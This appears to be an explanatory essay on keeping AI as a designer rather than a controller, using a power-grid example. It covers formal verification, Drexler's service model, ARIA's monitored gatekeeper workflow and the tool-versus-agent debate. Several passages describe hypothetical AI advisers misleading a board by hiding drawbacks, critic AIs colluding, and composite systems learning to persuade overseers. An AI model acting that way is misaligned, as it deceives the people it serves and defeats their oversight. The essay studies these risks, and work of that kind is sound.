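In his 2025 talk, Tegmark said that his collaborators were verifying Signal and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. According to Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO turned this into a public challenge, Signal Shot, in April 2026. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) divides the work much as in the grid example, with people writing the specifications, agents writing the proofs and Lean checking them. People also check that the proofs are readable and easy to maintain. According to an undated count in the Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying Dalek Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, 84 of the 607 functions in one cryptographic library had specifications, and 43 of those 84 had complete proofs.

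On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that agents in Google DeepMind's own system, AlphaProof Code, had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Verification at that level also catches errors introduced when a compiler turns source code into instructions for the chip.

The project took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents wrote the proofs, then audited them and flagged about 1% of the material for people to recheck. The team also put two old, fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered code was insecure. This is reassuring because a careless specification might have allowed the bugs.

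Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the machine instructions, though Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary mentions only "over three million lines". Nobody has to read all of that, because Lean checks it. But people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify the goals and describe the machine, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is one line to trust for every 250 of the 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs also assume that the low-level cryptography works. The 26,000 lines are nearly 90 times the length of the Metamath checker, so most of what people need to examine is now in the specification and the description of the machine.

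EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's team verified a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's protocol library. Earlier verification of parts of the code sped up the agents' work, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. DeepMind's researchers suggest power grid software as a later use, but The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* quotes Chaudhuri as saying that there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all software.

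In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two really hard steps were writing the code and writing the proof. The Signal proof is strong evidence that AI can now write very large proofs. It does not test their whole plan, because Signal's engineers had already designed the protocol and written the code, so no AI had to extract an algorithm from a neural network.

### How much of its knowledge can a network export?

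For that step, Tegmark relies on the conjecture that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge that can be extracted. He observes that cats can't code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into code. If he is right, systems close to superintelligence would be very good at exporting what they know as provably safe programs, so the networks most dangerous to deploy would also be the easiest to replace.

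The same observation had worried Tegmark and Omohundro two years earlier. If turning all of a system's knowledge into code takes the intelligence of an AGI, the method may not work until AGI exists, which some researchers think is too late. Having a separate AI read the network's weights might avoid this problem.

A comparison of cats and people is weak evidence for a trend because they differ in much more than intelligence, above all in language. Human experts also often can't explain how they do what they do best. For example, an experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why.

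A better test would compare networks with the programs that AI extracts from them. For example, suppose the task is to forecast how much power the rooftop solar panels on feeder C will produce. A simple average is close enough on 50% of days, a network on 90%, and the best program that an AI can extract from the network on 70%. The program has then recovered (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or half, of the network's advantage over the average. The conjecture would look right if this share rose over several generations of more intelligent networks, on many kinds of task, and wrong if it stayed flat or fell.

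Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a more controlled experiment. Researchers would train a network on the output of a known algorithm, such as the sorting method Quicksort, then test whether a tool could recover the algorithm from the network alone. Researchers would already know the right answer, but the experiment can't show whether a solar forecast has a compact algorithm behind it.

The vericoding scores and the Signal proofs make it less likely that the plan will fail for lack of proofs, but they don't measure the extractable share. An AI that can prove a sorting function correct may still be unable to write down how it forecasts the weather. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) is more relevant evidence. Its agents search for a faster version of an existing program, can replace the algorithm, and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old. The AI discovers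 something and delivers it as proved software, but the old program serves as the specification, and there is no such program to match for a solar forecast.

A grid operator may not need the conjecture to be true in general, because it needs only the knowledge that improves load shedding, and the least-load principle can be stated in one sentence. Tegmark's larger hope is to replace the most powerful networks, and for that even a rising share of exportable knowledge might not be enough. Suppose one network contains 100 useful pieces of knowledge and 10% can be exported, while its successor contains 1,000 and 20% can be exported. The conjecture holds, but the knowledge that can't be exported has grown from 90 pieces to 800, and anyone who wants to use it still has to run the network.

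## AI as a supplier of designs inside human organisations

Tegmark and Omohundro would trust an AI's design because it comes with a proof. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, relies instead on how people organise the work. In his scheme, several AI systems offer competing designs, others look for faults in them, and people choose among them.

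Drexler calls the scheme *Comprehensive AI Services*. A service is a limited task that an AI system performs for someone, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. The services are comprehensive when together they cover everything people want done, including the development of new services. He offers this as an alternative to the usual picture of superintelligence, in which one AI agent pursues its own goals in the world and keeps improving itself.

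### Developing a system and applying it

Drexler distinguishes the development of an AI system from its application. Google's translation software, for example, took a long time to develop, but the finished translator has no goal beyond translating the text it is given, and it doesn't contain the systems used to develop it. Developers can therefore use far more data and computation to build a product than it needs when it runs. They can also test it at length before release, because it stays the same while they test it.

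This boundary differs slightly from the one between design and control. A development system could give the example grid a written load-shedding rule, or it could deliver a neural network that picks which feeders to disconnect. In the second case, an AI would run the grid, though not the one that developed the network.

Drexler expects competition to favour direct AI control where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. However, he points out that people can take their time deciding to authorise a fast response. American planners, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for immediate counterstrikes. A load-shedding rule works the same way. If people can write down a good response in advance, the need for speed is no reason to let an AI choose which feeders to disconnect.

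### Automated research without a single agent

If AI can do AI research, each generation of systems can help to build a better one, and progress could become explosively fast. Drexler argues that this doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself, though many writers have assumed it does. He reasons that advances in AI will let people automate human tasks one after another, including the tasks that make up AI research.

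One system might search for better training methods while a second designs chips and a third builds tests. None of them needs the others' skills, and none has to improve itself or have goals about the outside world. A better training method from the first system can produce a better chip-designing system, whose chips then speed up the search for training methods. The improvement happens in the research process as a whole, much as it does among human researchers today.

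The argument shows that such an agent is unnecessary, but people may still build one. Drexler himself thinks so many people want AGI that someone will probably create it unless others actively prevent it, and economic pressure may also lead people to build it.

### One design task, divided

Drexler describes how AI systems could divide up engineering design. On the example grid, the work might go as follows.

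One AI system talks to the grid's managers about what they want. Another turns the conversation into a specification and checks with them where something is unclear. Three more systems each get the feeder data and an hour of computing time, but no connection to the relays. They propose three rules discussed earlier, one each: the fixed order A, B, C; the least-load rule; and the rotation that starts with the feeder that has gone longest without a cut.

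A testing system then simulates three shortages of 35 MW each. As before, A carries 50 MW, B 40 MW and C 60 MW.

| Rule | Feeders disconnected | Total disconnected | Most cuts on one feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | A, A, A | 150 MW | 3 |
| Least load | B, B, B | 120 MW | 3 |
| Rotation | A, B, C | 150 MW | 1 |

The fixed order can be ruled out because the least-load rule disconnects less power without cutting any feeder more often, and the rotation disconnects the same amount as the fixed order but shares the cuts more evenly. The choice between the other two depends on how much extra disconnection people will accept to make the cuts fairer. Drexler wants AI to present options like these with their costs, benefits and risks rather than maximise a single score, because people's preferences may not fit any consistent formula.

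Meanwhile, a critic system looks for faults. It might find that the rotation needs a record of past cuts, so a computer that loses this record when it restarts could begin with A every time. Another system explains the two remaining rules and the critic's finding to the grid's board, which adopts one rule or sends both back. The next round of design then uses reports on how the adopted rule performs.

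A single superintelligent agent would also have to do all of these subtasks, but it would do them internally, where nobody could inspect the intermediate results. Drexler adds that developers will optimise each system for its own task, which leaves it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is too confident, because pressure for efficiency removes only waste large enough to matter, and a proposer that spent a thousandth of its time on something else would lose almost nothing. Elsewhere in the report he claims only that a system's unknown activities won't be both resource-intensive and irrelevant to its job, which doesn't rule out irrelevant activities that use few resources.

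### Advice that gains nothing from persuasion

An AI adviser with no access to the grid's relays could still influence the grid by misleading the board. Drexler's remedy is for developers to choose carefully what they optimise the adviser for.

Suppose a new rule would spare customers v = 10 hours of power cuts a year, and the board would adopt it with probability p = 0.5 if the AI adviser described it honestly. Developers who train the adviser to reduce power cuts reward it for p × v, which is 5 hours. If the adviser hides the rule's drawbacks and raises p to 0.9, it scores 9. But if developers reward it for v alone, which is the benefit if the board adopts the rule, it scores 10 either way, so it gains nothing by hiding the drawbacks.

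This works as long as the score excludes p. A simulator can estimate v without measuring whether anyone would accept the rule. If developers instead train the adviser on which of its past designs the board adopted, they are rewarding p again. Drexler warns of a similar problem in the market, where the most popular advisers may be those that optimise for appeal.

### What changed after language models

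In his 2019 report, Drexler imagined many specialised systems, each trained for its own task. He later proposed revisiting the report, noting that OpenAI had published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after it came out. Large language models can write, criticise and explain a proposal, so developers no longer need a separate system for each of these tasks.

Drexler's early 2023 post *The Open Agency Model* adapts the scheme to such models. In an "open agency", which works like an organisation, some models draw up competing plans, others criticise them, and various agents carry out the chosen plan within schedules and budgets. People supply the goals as prompts and can revise the plans as the work proceeds. Drexler doesn't specify which systems fill these roles, and says that "arbitrarily-capable models" could fill any or all of them. The safeguard now lies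 mainly in the relations between the roles. A planner has to write out its plan so that others can use it, and critics can reject a badly explained plan.

The model also goes beyond supplying designs because it includes agents that carry out the plans. Drexler's examples are large projects, such as building a factory or developing a drug, which leave time for review along the way. A grid operator might assign an agent to install the new rule in every relay by Friday and then stop. To keep design strictly separate from control, the operator would have to give that job to ordinary software or to its own technicians.

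One reader's comment on *The Open Agency Model* questions how much people contribute by choosing among proposals. Even if they could compare four billion proposals, their choice would supply only about 32 bits (2³² is roughly four billion), or 4 bytes, while a proposal for an advanced task would contain thousands of bytes. A board that picks one of two load-shedding rules supplies a single bit. The reader suggests giving feedback repeatedly, so that each comparison shapes the next proposals. This is a good argument against leaving people only the final choice. They have to convey most of what they want earlier, through the specification and their reasons for sending designs back, and the 2019 scheme includes that kind of conversation.

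Since 2024, Drexler has developed these ideas in the essay series *AI Prospects*. He looks back on 27 of the essays in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity" and says people can steer it through structured workflows. The series gives much more space to what people could do with such a resource. For example, he argues that the prospect of abundance would change what rival powers stand to gain from competing, and that better verification could help them cooperate.

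*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that current systems show "responsive agency": they apply intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. It attributes this to how developers select and train AI, which differs greatly from biological evolution. This is the default, but a developer could still set out to build a system that pursues long-term goals of its own.

### Aguirre would limit the designer too

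Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also wants AI to remain a tool, but he doesn't think organisation alone can make every AI safe to use. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A tool may have one or two of these properties, though two already call for great care. He would "close the gates" to systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people.

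In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre sets two conditions for human control. People must be centrally involved in what the system does and must not delegate key decisions to it. If the system has any autonomy, it must also come with guarantees that limit what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability and a reason to believe it, as in other safety-critical fields.

For the example grid, a guarantee might be that faulty equipment will disconnect the hospital on feeder H less than once in 10,000 years. If there are ten shortages a year, the chance of such a fault has to stay below one in 100,000 per shortage. The engineers would have to support that figure with test records or an analysis of the relays. An assurance that the designing AI is very capable would not count. Aguirre hopes that formal proof can bring some failure rates close to zero.

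He would also restrict the AI that does the designing. He proposes hard legal caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI, enforced by security features in the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, even if they had not been careless. Makers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability. The most capable systems would need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop or deploy them.

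Because the caps apply to computation, they could rule out a very powerful designer even if it had no connection to the relays. They would still allow a narrow system that is superhuman at one task, such as the Go program AlphaGo. Drexler, by contrast, argues that superintelligent systems can safely supply designs if people divide the work properly, and that they could even help solve the problem of controlling AI.

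Aguirre admits that his limits would delay some medical advances. He accepts this delay because people who wait can still have most of the benefits later, whereas a disaster may be irreversible. The choice between the two positions depends largely on whether rival AI systems would reliably expose faults that no person could find. If they would, Aguirre's caps give up useful designs for little gain in safety. Otherwise, a board that receives designs from a superintelligence has no good way to tell a sound design from one meant to cause harm.

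### Could the services combine into an agent?

The main objection to Drexler is that limited services may together amount to the agent he wants to avoid. He accepts that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in a reply to Drexler on the Alignment Forum that either the separate services lack the general intelligence needed for the important work, or one of them has enough of it to be dangerous by itself. The 2019 report argues that many specialists can together do what a general agent would do, which would avoid this dilemma. The open agency model largely allows for the second possibility, since a very capable AI model can fill any role. Its safety then depends on whether the other AI models catch a dangerous one.

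Drexler expects them to, because he thinks collusion between AI systems is fragile. In his 2019 analysis, collusion is hardest when there are many participants with different histories and aims, when they can't see most of each other's actions, and when a single defector can ruin the scheme. People can arrange all of these conditions by using several critics, giving each different information and starting each with no memory of earlier tasks.

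Differences among the critics matter most. Suppose five critics each have an even chance of noticing a hidden flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, all five may miss it half the time, even without collusion. One language model playing every role would lack the differences that the specialists of 2019 would naturally have had. In the Alignment Forum exchange, Drexler relies on "intentional diversity", so whoever sets up the system has to deliberately choose models that differ.

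Another reader of *The Open Agency Model* raises a harder version of the objection, that the whole can drift even if every part is well behaved, just as a company of decent people can do harm. On the grid, suppose one system proposes rules, another shortlists them for the board, and a third uses the board's decisions to improve the proposer. Over repeated rounds, the process favours whatever the board tends to accept, including rules with flaws that it tends to overlook. In effect, the three systems are learning to persuade the board, although none of them has that as its task.

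Drexler recognises such tendencies and compares them to those of the global economy, which acquires resources and improves technology without any central plan. He argues that it would be a mistake to attribute a will to either. That is a fair reply to predictions of a scheming mastermind, but harm can occur without anyone planning it, as when fishing fleets empty a sea. Drexler also argues that developers will notice unexpected behaviour and learn to avoid the arrangements that produce it, which he considers easier with stable, task-focused components than with an agent that modifies itself. It probably is, provided that the early failures are visible. A board that keeps approving rules with the same hidden flaw may see nothing wrong until a shortage exposes it.

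Aguirre's proposal is open to the same objection. *Engineering the future* would allow composite systems that are highly general and highly capable as a whole, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people keep strict control. Such a composite already has two of the three properties he treats as dangerous. If its operators gradually stop reviewing what it does, it also gains the third, autonomy, even though every component is still within the cap.

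## Certified controllers that may themselves be learned

Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with a probability of failure and a justification for it. With such a guarantee, engineers might not need to keep neural networks out of the running system. A trained network could pick the feeders on the example grid if someone had shown how rarely it would cause harm. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research for the British government, has put £59 million into a programme to pursue this idea, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", designed the programme and was its first director.

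*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the theory of guaranteed safe systems, which need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. This guarantee doesn't depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it, so a neural network that runs the grid itself can qualify. The proved software of Tegmark and Omohundro, two of the paper's 17 authors, also belongs to this family, because the verifier can examine the AI's output instead of the AI itself.

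Where people's behaviour matters, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model allow a range of possibilities and that the guarantee hold for all of them. On the example grid, a guarantee that assumes a flow of 60 MW on feeder C fails when solar panels reverse the flow. A model that allows any flow from −10 to 60 MW supports a guarantee that holds in any weather, but only for shortages up to 90 MW, using A and B alone.

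### The gatekeeper workflow

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's thesis, describes how an organisation would get from an ordinary AI model to a controller it can connect.

Engineers would start by modelling the grid's feeders and generators and the ways they can fail. AI would help by extracting figures from spreadsheets and proposing equations. Engineers would then audit the whole grid model, because every later guarantee depends on it. They would also work with the AI to write the specification. Dalrymple's example is a limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

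Next, an AI trains the controller by adapting a large general-purpose model into a network that does one job and is easy to verify. Another AI searches for a proof that this network meets the specification, and delivers the proof as a certificate. A proof checker then tests the certificate, and the network is connected to the grid only if the certificate is valid. This checkpoint makes the workflow a *gatekeeper*.

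While the network is running, a monitor compares incoming measurements with the world model. If they disagree, or if the network's safety can no longer be verified, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well, but its guarantee holds in a wider range of situations. On the grid, it could be the written rule that disconnects A, then B, then C.

### The same limit for every starting condition

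Dalrymple doesn't think testing can replace the certificate. Developers usually test a model on a finite set of questions, or ask skilled users to provoke it into doing something dangerous. Neither method reveals much about situations that nobody tried. He proposes a stricter criterion:

```
For every plausible starting condition c:
    probability of an unsafe outcome, starting from c  ≤  p
```

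Suppose a network has learned to disconnect whichever combination of feeders A, B and C carries the least power while still covering the shortage. Each feeder has a breaker that sticks once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the others. The starting condition is the size of the shortage, up to 150 MW, and the outcome is unsafe if the grid disconnects too little power. Since the network never disconnects more feeders than it needs, a single stuck breaker always leaves the grid short.

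| Shortage | Feeders disconnected | Probability of an unsafe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 MW | One | 0.1% |
| Over 60 and up to 110 MW | Two | About 0.2% |
| Over 110 and up to 150 MW | Three | About 0.3% |

If people have set p at 0.2%, the network fails, because the risk is too high for shortages over 110 MW. A test on past shortages could easily miss this. If nine in ten of them were below 60 MW and the rest above 110 MW, the average risk would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.3% = 0.12%, well within the limit.

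The engineers could solve the problem by installing breakers that stick half as often, without changing the network. The highest risk then falls to about 0.15%, and the system passes. The guarantee covers the network together with the equipment around it, so better equipment can make up for a controller's weaknesses.

The table assumes that the network picks the least-load combination for every possible shortage. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting the network's weights, so someone has to prove it.

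### A certificate for a controller nobody can read

A certificate, like the software proofs described earlier, can be much easier to check than to find. One kind, a *barrier function*, defines a boundary that the system cannot cross between its starting states and the states it must never reach.

Suppose a neural network controls a large battery that keeps the grid's frequency near 50 hertz (Hz). Let x be the number of hertz by which the frequency is too low, so x = 0.5 means 49.5 Hz, and x is negative when the frequency is too high. Every second, the network chooses a correction u(x), and changes in demand add a disturbance d of at most 0.1 Hz in either direction:

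```
next x = x − u(x) + d
```

The battery takes over when the frequency is within 0.5 Hz of its target. A deviation of 1 Hz is unsafe (49 Hz is where some British trains shut down in 2019). As the barrier function, take B(x) = |x| − 0.6, which puts the fence at 0.6 Hz. It proves the battery safe if three things are true:

1. B is zero or less in every starting state. The largest starting deviation is 0.5 Hz, which gives B = −0.1.
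2. B is positive in every unsafe state. The smallest unsafe deviation is 1 Hz, which gives B = 0.4.
3. No single step leads from a state where B is zero or less to one where it is positive.

Only the third condition depends on the network. Suppose a verification tool shows that, everywhere inside the fence, the network corrects at least 30% of the deviation and never more than all of it. At most 70% of 0.6 Hz, or 0.42 Hz, then remains, and the disturbance can raise this to 0.52 Hz. That is still inside the fence, so the same argument applies to every later second, and the frequency never gets 1 Hz away from its target.

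To establish the 30% figure, the tool can divide the range from −0.6 to 0.6 into short intervals. For each interval, it works through the network layer by layer to calculate upper and lower limits on the network's output. These limits hold for every value in the interval, including untested ones. If the network pushes the frequency the wrong way at x = 0.55, the check fails there. Dalrymple suggests adding such counterexamples to the training data and retraining the network.

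The certificate proves one fact about the network's behaviour without explaining the rest. Nobody has to know, for example, why the network corrects a particular deviation by 0.31 Hz rather than 0.29 Hz.

A related certificate, a *Lyapunov function*, shows that a system recovers. Here, the size of the deviation, |x|, can serve as one because, if the disturbances stop, it shrinks each second to at most 70% of its previous value. A deviation of 0.5 Hz would then fall below 0.09 Hz within five seconds.

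Dalrymple's criterion requires a probability, which neither certificate gives. Engineers can bound this probability with a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. If such a quantity is never negative, starts at no more than 0.002 and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.2%. For the same reason, a gambler who brings £2 to a casino with fair games and no credit has at most a 0.2% chance of ever holding £1,000.

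A real grid's state has thousands of variables, so nobody could guess a suitable certificate. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the thesis (May 2026), proposes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. But checking also gets harder with more variables. If 100 intervals are enough for one variable, dividing ten variables the same way produces 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, boxes. Better tools don't divide everything so evenly, but Dalrymple acknowledges that covering every case in advance can take exponentially more computation as a system grows.

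### Using a controller without proving anything about it

One way around this difficulty is to prove that the backup controller is safe instead of the main controller. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a single certificate that covers all three together.

In the battery example, the main controller could be an AI much too large to verify. If the frequency is 0.5 Hz too low and the AI proposes a change that would lower it by another 0.1 Hz, the worst disturbance would bring the deviation to 0.7 Hz, which is outside the fence. The monitor therefore rejects the proposal and uses the backup, a written rule that corrects half of any deviation. The backup leaves a deviation of 0.25 Hz, or at most 0.35 Hz after a disturbance. Even starting at the fence, the backup would leave at most 0.4 Hz. The frequency therefore stays inside the fence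 whatever the AI proposes, without any proof about the AI itself.

The monitor also has to detect when the world model is wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a model that is wrong in one hour out of 10,000, this bound is 0.9999²⁴, or 99.8%, over a day, but 0.9999⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 42%, over a year. If the frequency suddenly moves 0.3 Hz further than the battery's correction explains, the assumption about disturbances is false, so the proof for the written backup no longer applies either. The monitor then has to switch to something that doesn't depend on that assumption, such as disconnecting feeders.

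The Safeguarded AI programme accepts both networks certified in advance and large AIs behind a monitor. Only the certified network comes close to design-control separation, because it keeps working after engineers switch off the AI that trained it. The monitored AI still chooses the actions, as it would behind a shield.

### Why the programme changed direction

Beyond building better grid controllers, Dalrymple originally hoped to persuade rival countries and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought it could be rational for them to agree if AI inside such systems became good enough to defend humanity against rogue AI in less than 15 years and, until then, delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

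ARIA divided the work into three strands. The first would build the tools for writing world models and checking certificates. The second, with £18 million, would develop the AI that uses these tools. The third would apply the results in areas such as energy and medicine. ARIA planned to choose a single non-profit organisation for the second strand and funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, according to the archived calls on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

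ARIA never chose one. It dropped the strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary models would soon gain many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund, and that the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner.

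His forecast looks good for proofs about software, since AI agents verified Signal's core protections a year later. But the strand was also supposed to show, at least in simulation, that a learned controller for an important and complex system could have verified safety limits and still outperform controllers without them. That experiment has yet to be run, though stronger general-purpose models make it easier. It would provide the most direct evidence for the whole position, but ARIA now treats certified control of physical systems as something to attempt when the tools are more mature.

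In 2026, ARIA also cancelled a planned call for further applications in physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than giving the public general access through a chat interface. The plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved it.

Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann succeeded him as director. In her version of the thesis, the £18 million goes to the tools, and she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. It could succeed without the cooperation between rivals that Dalrymple's original plan needed, because a verified component can protect the organisation that installs it even if nobody else adopts the workflow.

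ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once had their own wires but now run over the internet. Such a firewall is fixed code, so the programme that made the case for certifying learned controllers is putting its newest funding into much the same kind of product that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

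### What the application projects have delivered

The application projects that ARIA had already funded are continuing to their scheduled end. So far, they have mostly produced models, software and a better understanding of what users need. None appears to have reported a certified controller operating in a real critical system.

One of the best-documented projects is about the supply of medicines. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* describes how the start-up HASH spent 2025 interviewing more than 80 supply chain professionals at over 40 companies. HASH built a library of supply chain processes and, with the University of Oxford and others, turned them into mathematical models. It also created synthetic data for simulations and worked with companies to identify possible pilots.

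The interviews revealed that part of a world model exists only in people's heads. HASH found that planners often keep the logic of their decisions in mind and negotiate it informally, using spreadsheets to fill the gaps between official systems. In ARIA's June interview *HASH* (2026), the company's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, says that a supply chain that looks like ten steps may have 50 steps and 20 branches. An AI can't extract the extra steps and branches from company records because nobody wrote them down. The effort may still be worthwhile because, as Vilkinsons explains, an AI that is right 99% of the time is good enough for a sales tool, but not for making sure that a hospital doesn't run out of a drug. For the following year, he hoped to move "from technical foundations into real-world applications". HASH's blog post *Safeguarded AI* invites more industrial partners to test the technology.

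SAGEflex, a project at Oxford, is closer to the example grid. It aims to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries so that they draw less power when supply is short. A central computer can't easily direct so many devices, so the researchers train many AI controllers to work together. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* says that grid operators aren't adopting this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The project's main results in 2026 were a training method that takes account of the network's limits and a demonstration that data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by adjusting the power use of their chips. Both advance learned control, but PSAL Oxford doesn't claim a safety certificate for either.

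A third project, by AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham, runs until November 2027, according to the University of Birmingham's *Safeguarded AI TA3*. The programme is due to finish at the end of that year, which leaves little time for a controller to go from a pilot to routine use.

### Certification with less human oversight

Ammann envisages people being able to trust AI to operate in "domains that today require human-in-the-loop oversight at every step". The AI would work faster, on larger systems and with stronger guarantees than a human team could manage. Rivelli and others want separation partly to keep AI from operating such systems, but if Ammann's programme succeeds, a certificate would be a reason to let AI operate them.

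The main difference between a written load-shedding rule and a certified learned controller is how much people can know about what they are approving. Nobody approves each action in either case, but in Dalrymple's thesis people still decide what risk is acceptable and whether each new deployment goes ahead.

Suppose the grid's board has a certificate showing that a network covers any shortage up to 150 MW with a probability of at least 99.8% and never disconnects the hospital on feeder H. The network might share the cuts fairly among A, B and C, or it might cut off B whenever it can. The certificate would be equally valid in either case, because the specification doesn't cover fairness. The board would notice the words "always start with B" in a written rule, even if it had never thought about fairness. With a network, it can rely only on the properties someone remembered to specify, so auditing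 the specification becomes a much larger part of human control.

Automatic checking could also weaken human control over deployment. If an AI retrained the battery's network every night and installed it with a new certificate, no person would have chosen the version in use, just as with an AI that keeps rewriting the load-shedding rule. Dalrymple's requirement for a human decision prevents this only if each retrained network counts as a new deployment. Otherwise, the gatekeeper's automatic check replaces the human decision that separation requires.

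Supporters of certification can reply that a readable rule isn't always an option. If only a learned controller can coordinate millions of car batteries well enough, insisting on fixed code means either giving up the benefit or leaving people to supervise a system that is too fast for them. A proved limit on the harm the controller can do is better than that kind of supervision. For load shedding, where a short written rule already works, a certified network would have to perform much better to justify giving up a rule people can read.

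## The case that separation will not last

Ammann and Dalrymple would let AI run some systems once it has a certificate, but sceptics of separation expect AI to end up running them with or without one. Their main reason is competition. If operators that hand control to AI do better than those that only take designs from it, the second group will have to hand over control too or shrink. The argument predates today's language models and began as a dispute about whether a very capable AI could remain a tool.

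### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, did not plan to recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent pursuing goals. He thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

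In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays the answer, while the agent carries it out. On the example grid, a tool would show "A, B and C" on a screen, and an agent would open the breakers. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all existing software, so Karnofsky expected them to be able to leave out the action in an AGI too.

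Some people had already told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that security measures were needed to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the institute, but it gives no reason to think that tools would survive competition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that "just show people the plan" is simple to say in English but hard to carry out. A superhuman planner might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading it that the protein would fold as predicted. He also denied that software normally waits for approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without it, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People are usually left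 out because consulting them takes too much time or money, or adds too little.

These examples weaken the case for AI that only advises, but not the case for separating AI design from direct control. Stability control is largely a fixed program, so an AI could have designed it without being connected to the brakes.

### Gwern's two claims

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools because they are worth more to their users and because they learn better.

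The economic claim relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the remaining parts come to account for most of the time. Suppose an AI takes two seconds to choose feeders and a person takes another two to approve the choice. Removing the person would make the process twice as fast. If better chips cut the AI's time to 0.02 seconds, removing the person would cut the total from 2.02 seconds to 0.02, making the process about 100 times as fast. An operator therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI gets faster.

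Gwern adds that people eventually make the results worse. In advanced chess, where each player works with a chess program, players at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, victories came increasingly from human errors that the opposing program could exploit, including misclicks. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings before the game.

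Separation avoids the simple version of this argument, since a relay applies its load-shedding rule without waiting for a person. People slow things down only when the rule needs replacing. Suppose an AI takes 30 days to design a rule and the grid's board takes 30 days to decide on it, so the grid can have a new rule every 60 days. If the AI cuts its design time to one day, the grid can have a new rule every 31 days with the board's review, or every day without it.

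The economic claim depends most on how quickly a good rule goes out of date. Daily updates gain almost nothing if the feeders hardly change from year to year, but if conditions change every hour, the operator has a strong reason to let the AI install its own updates, which gives the AI control of the grid. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

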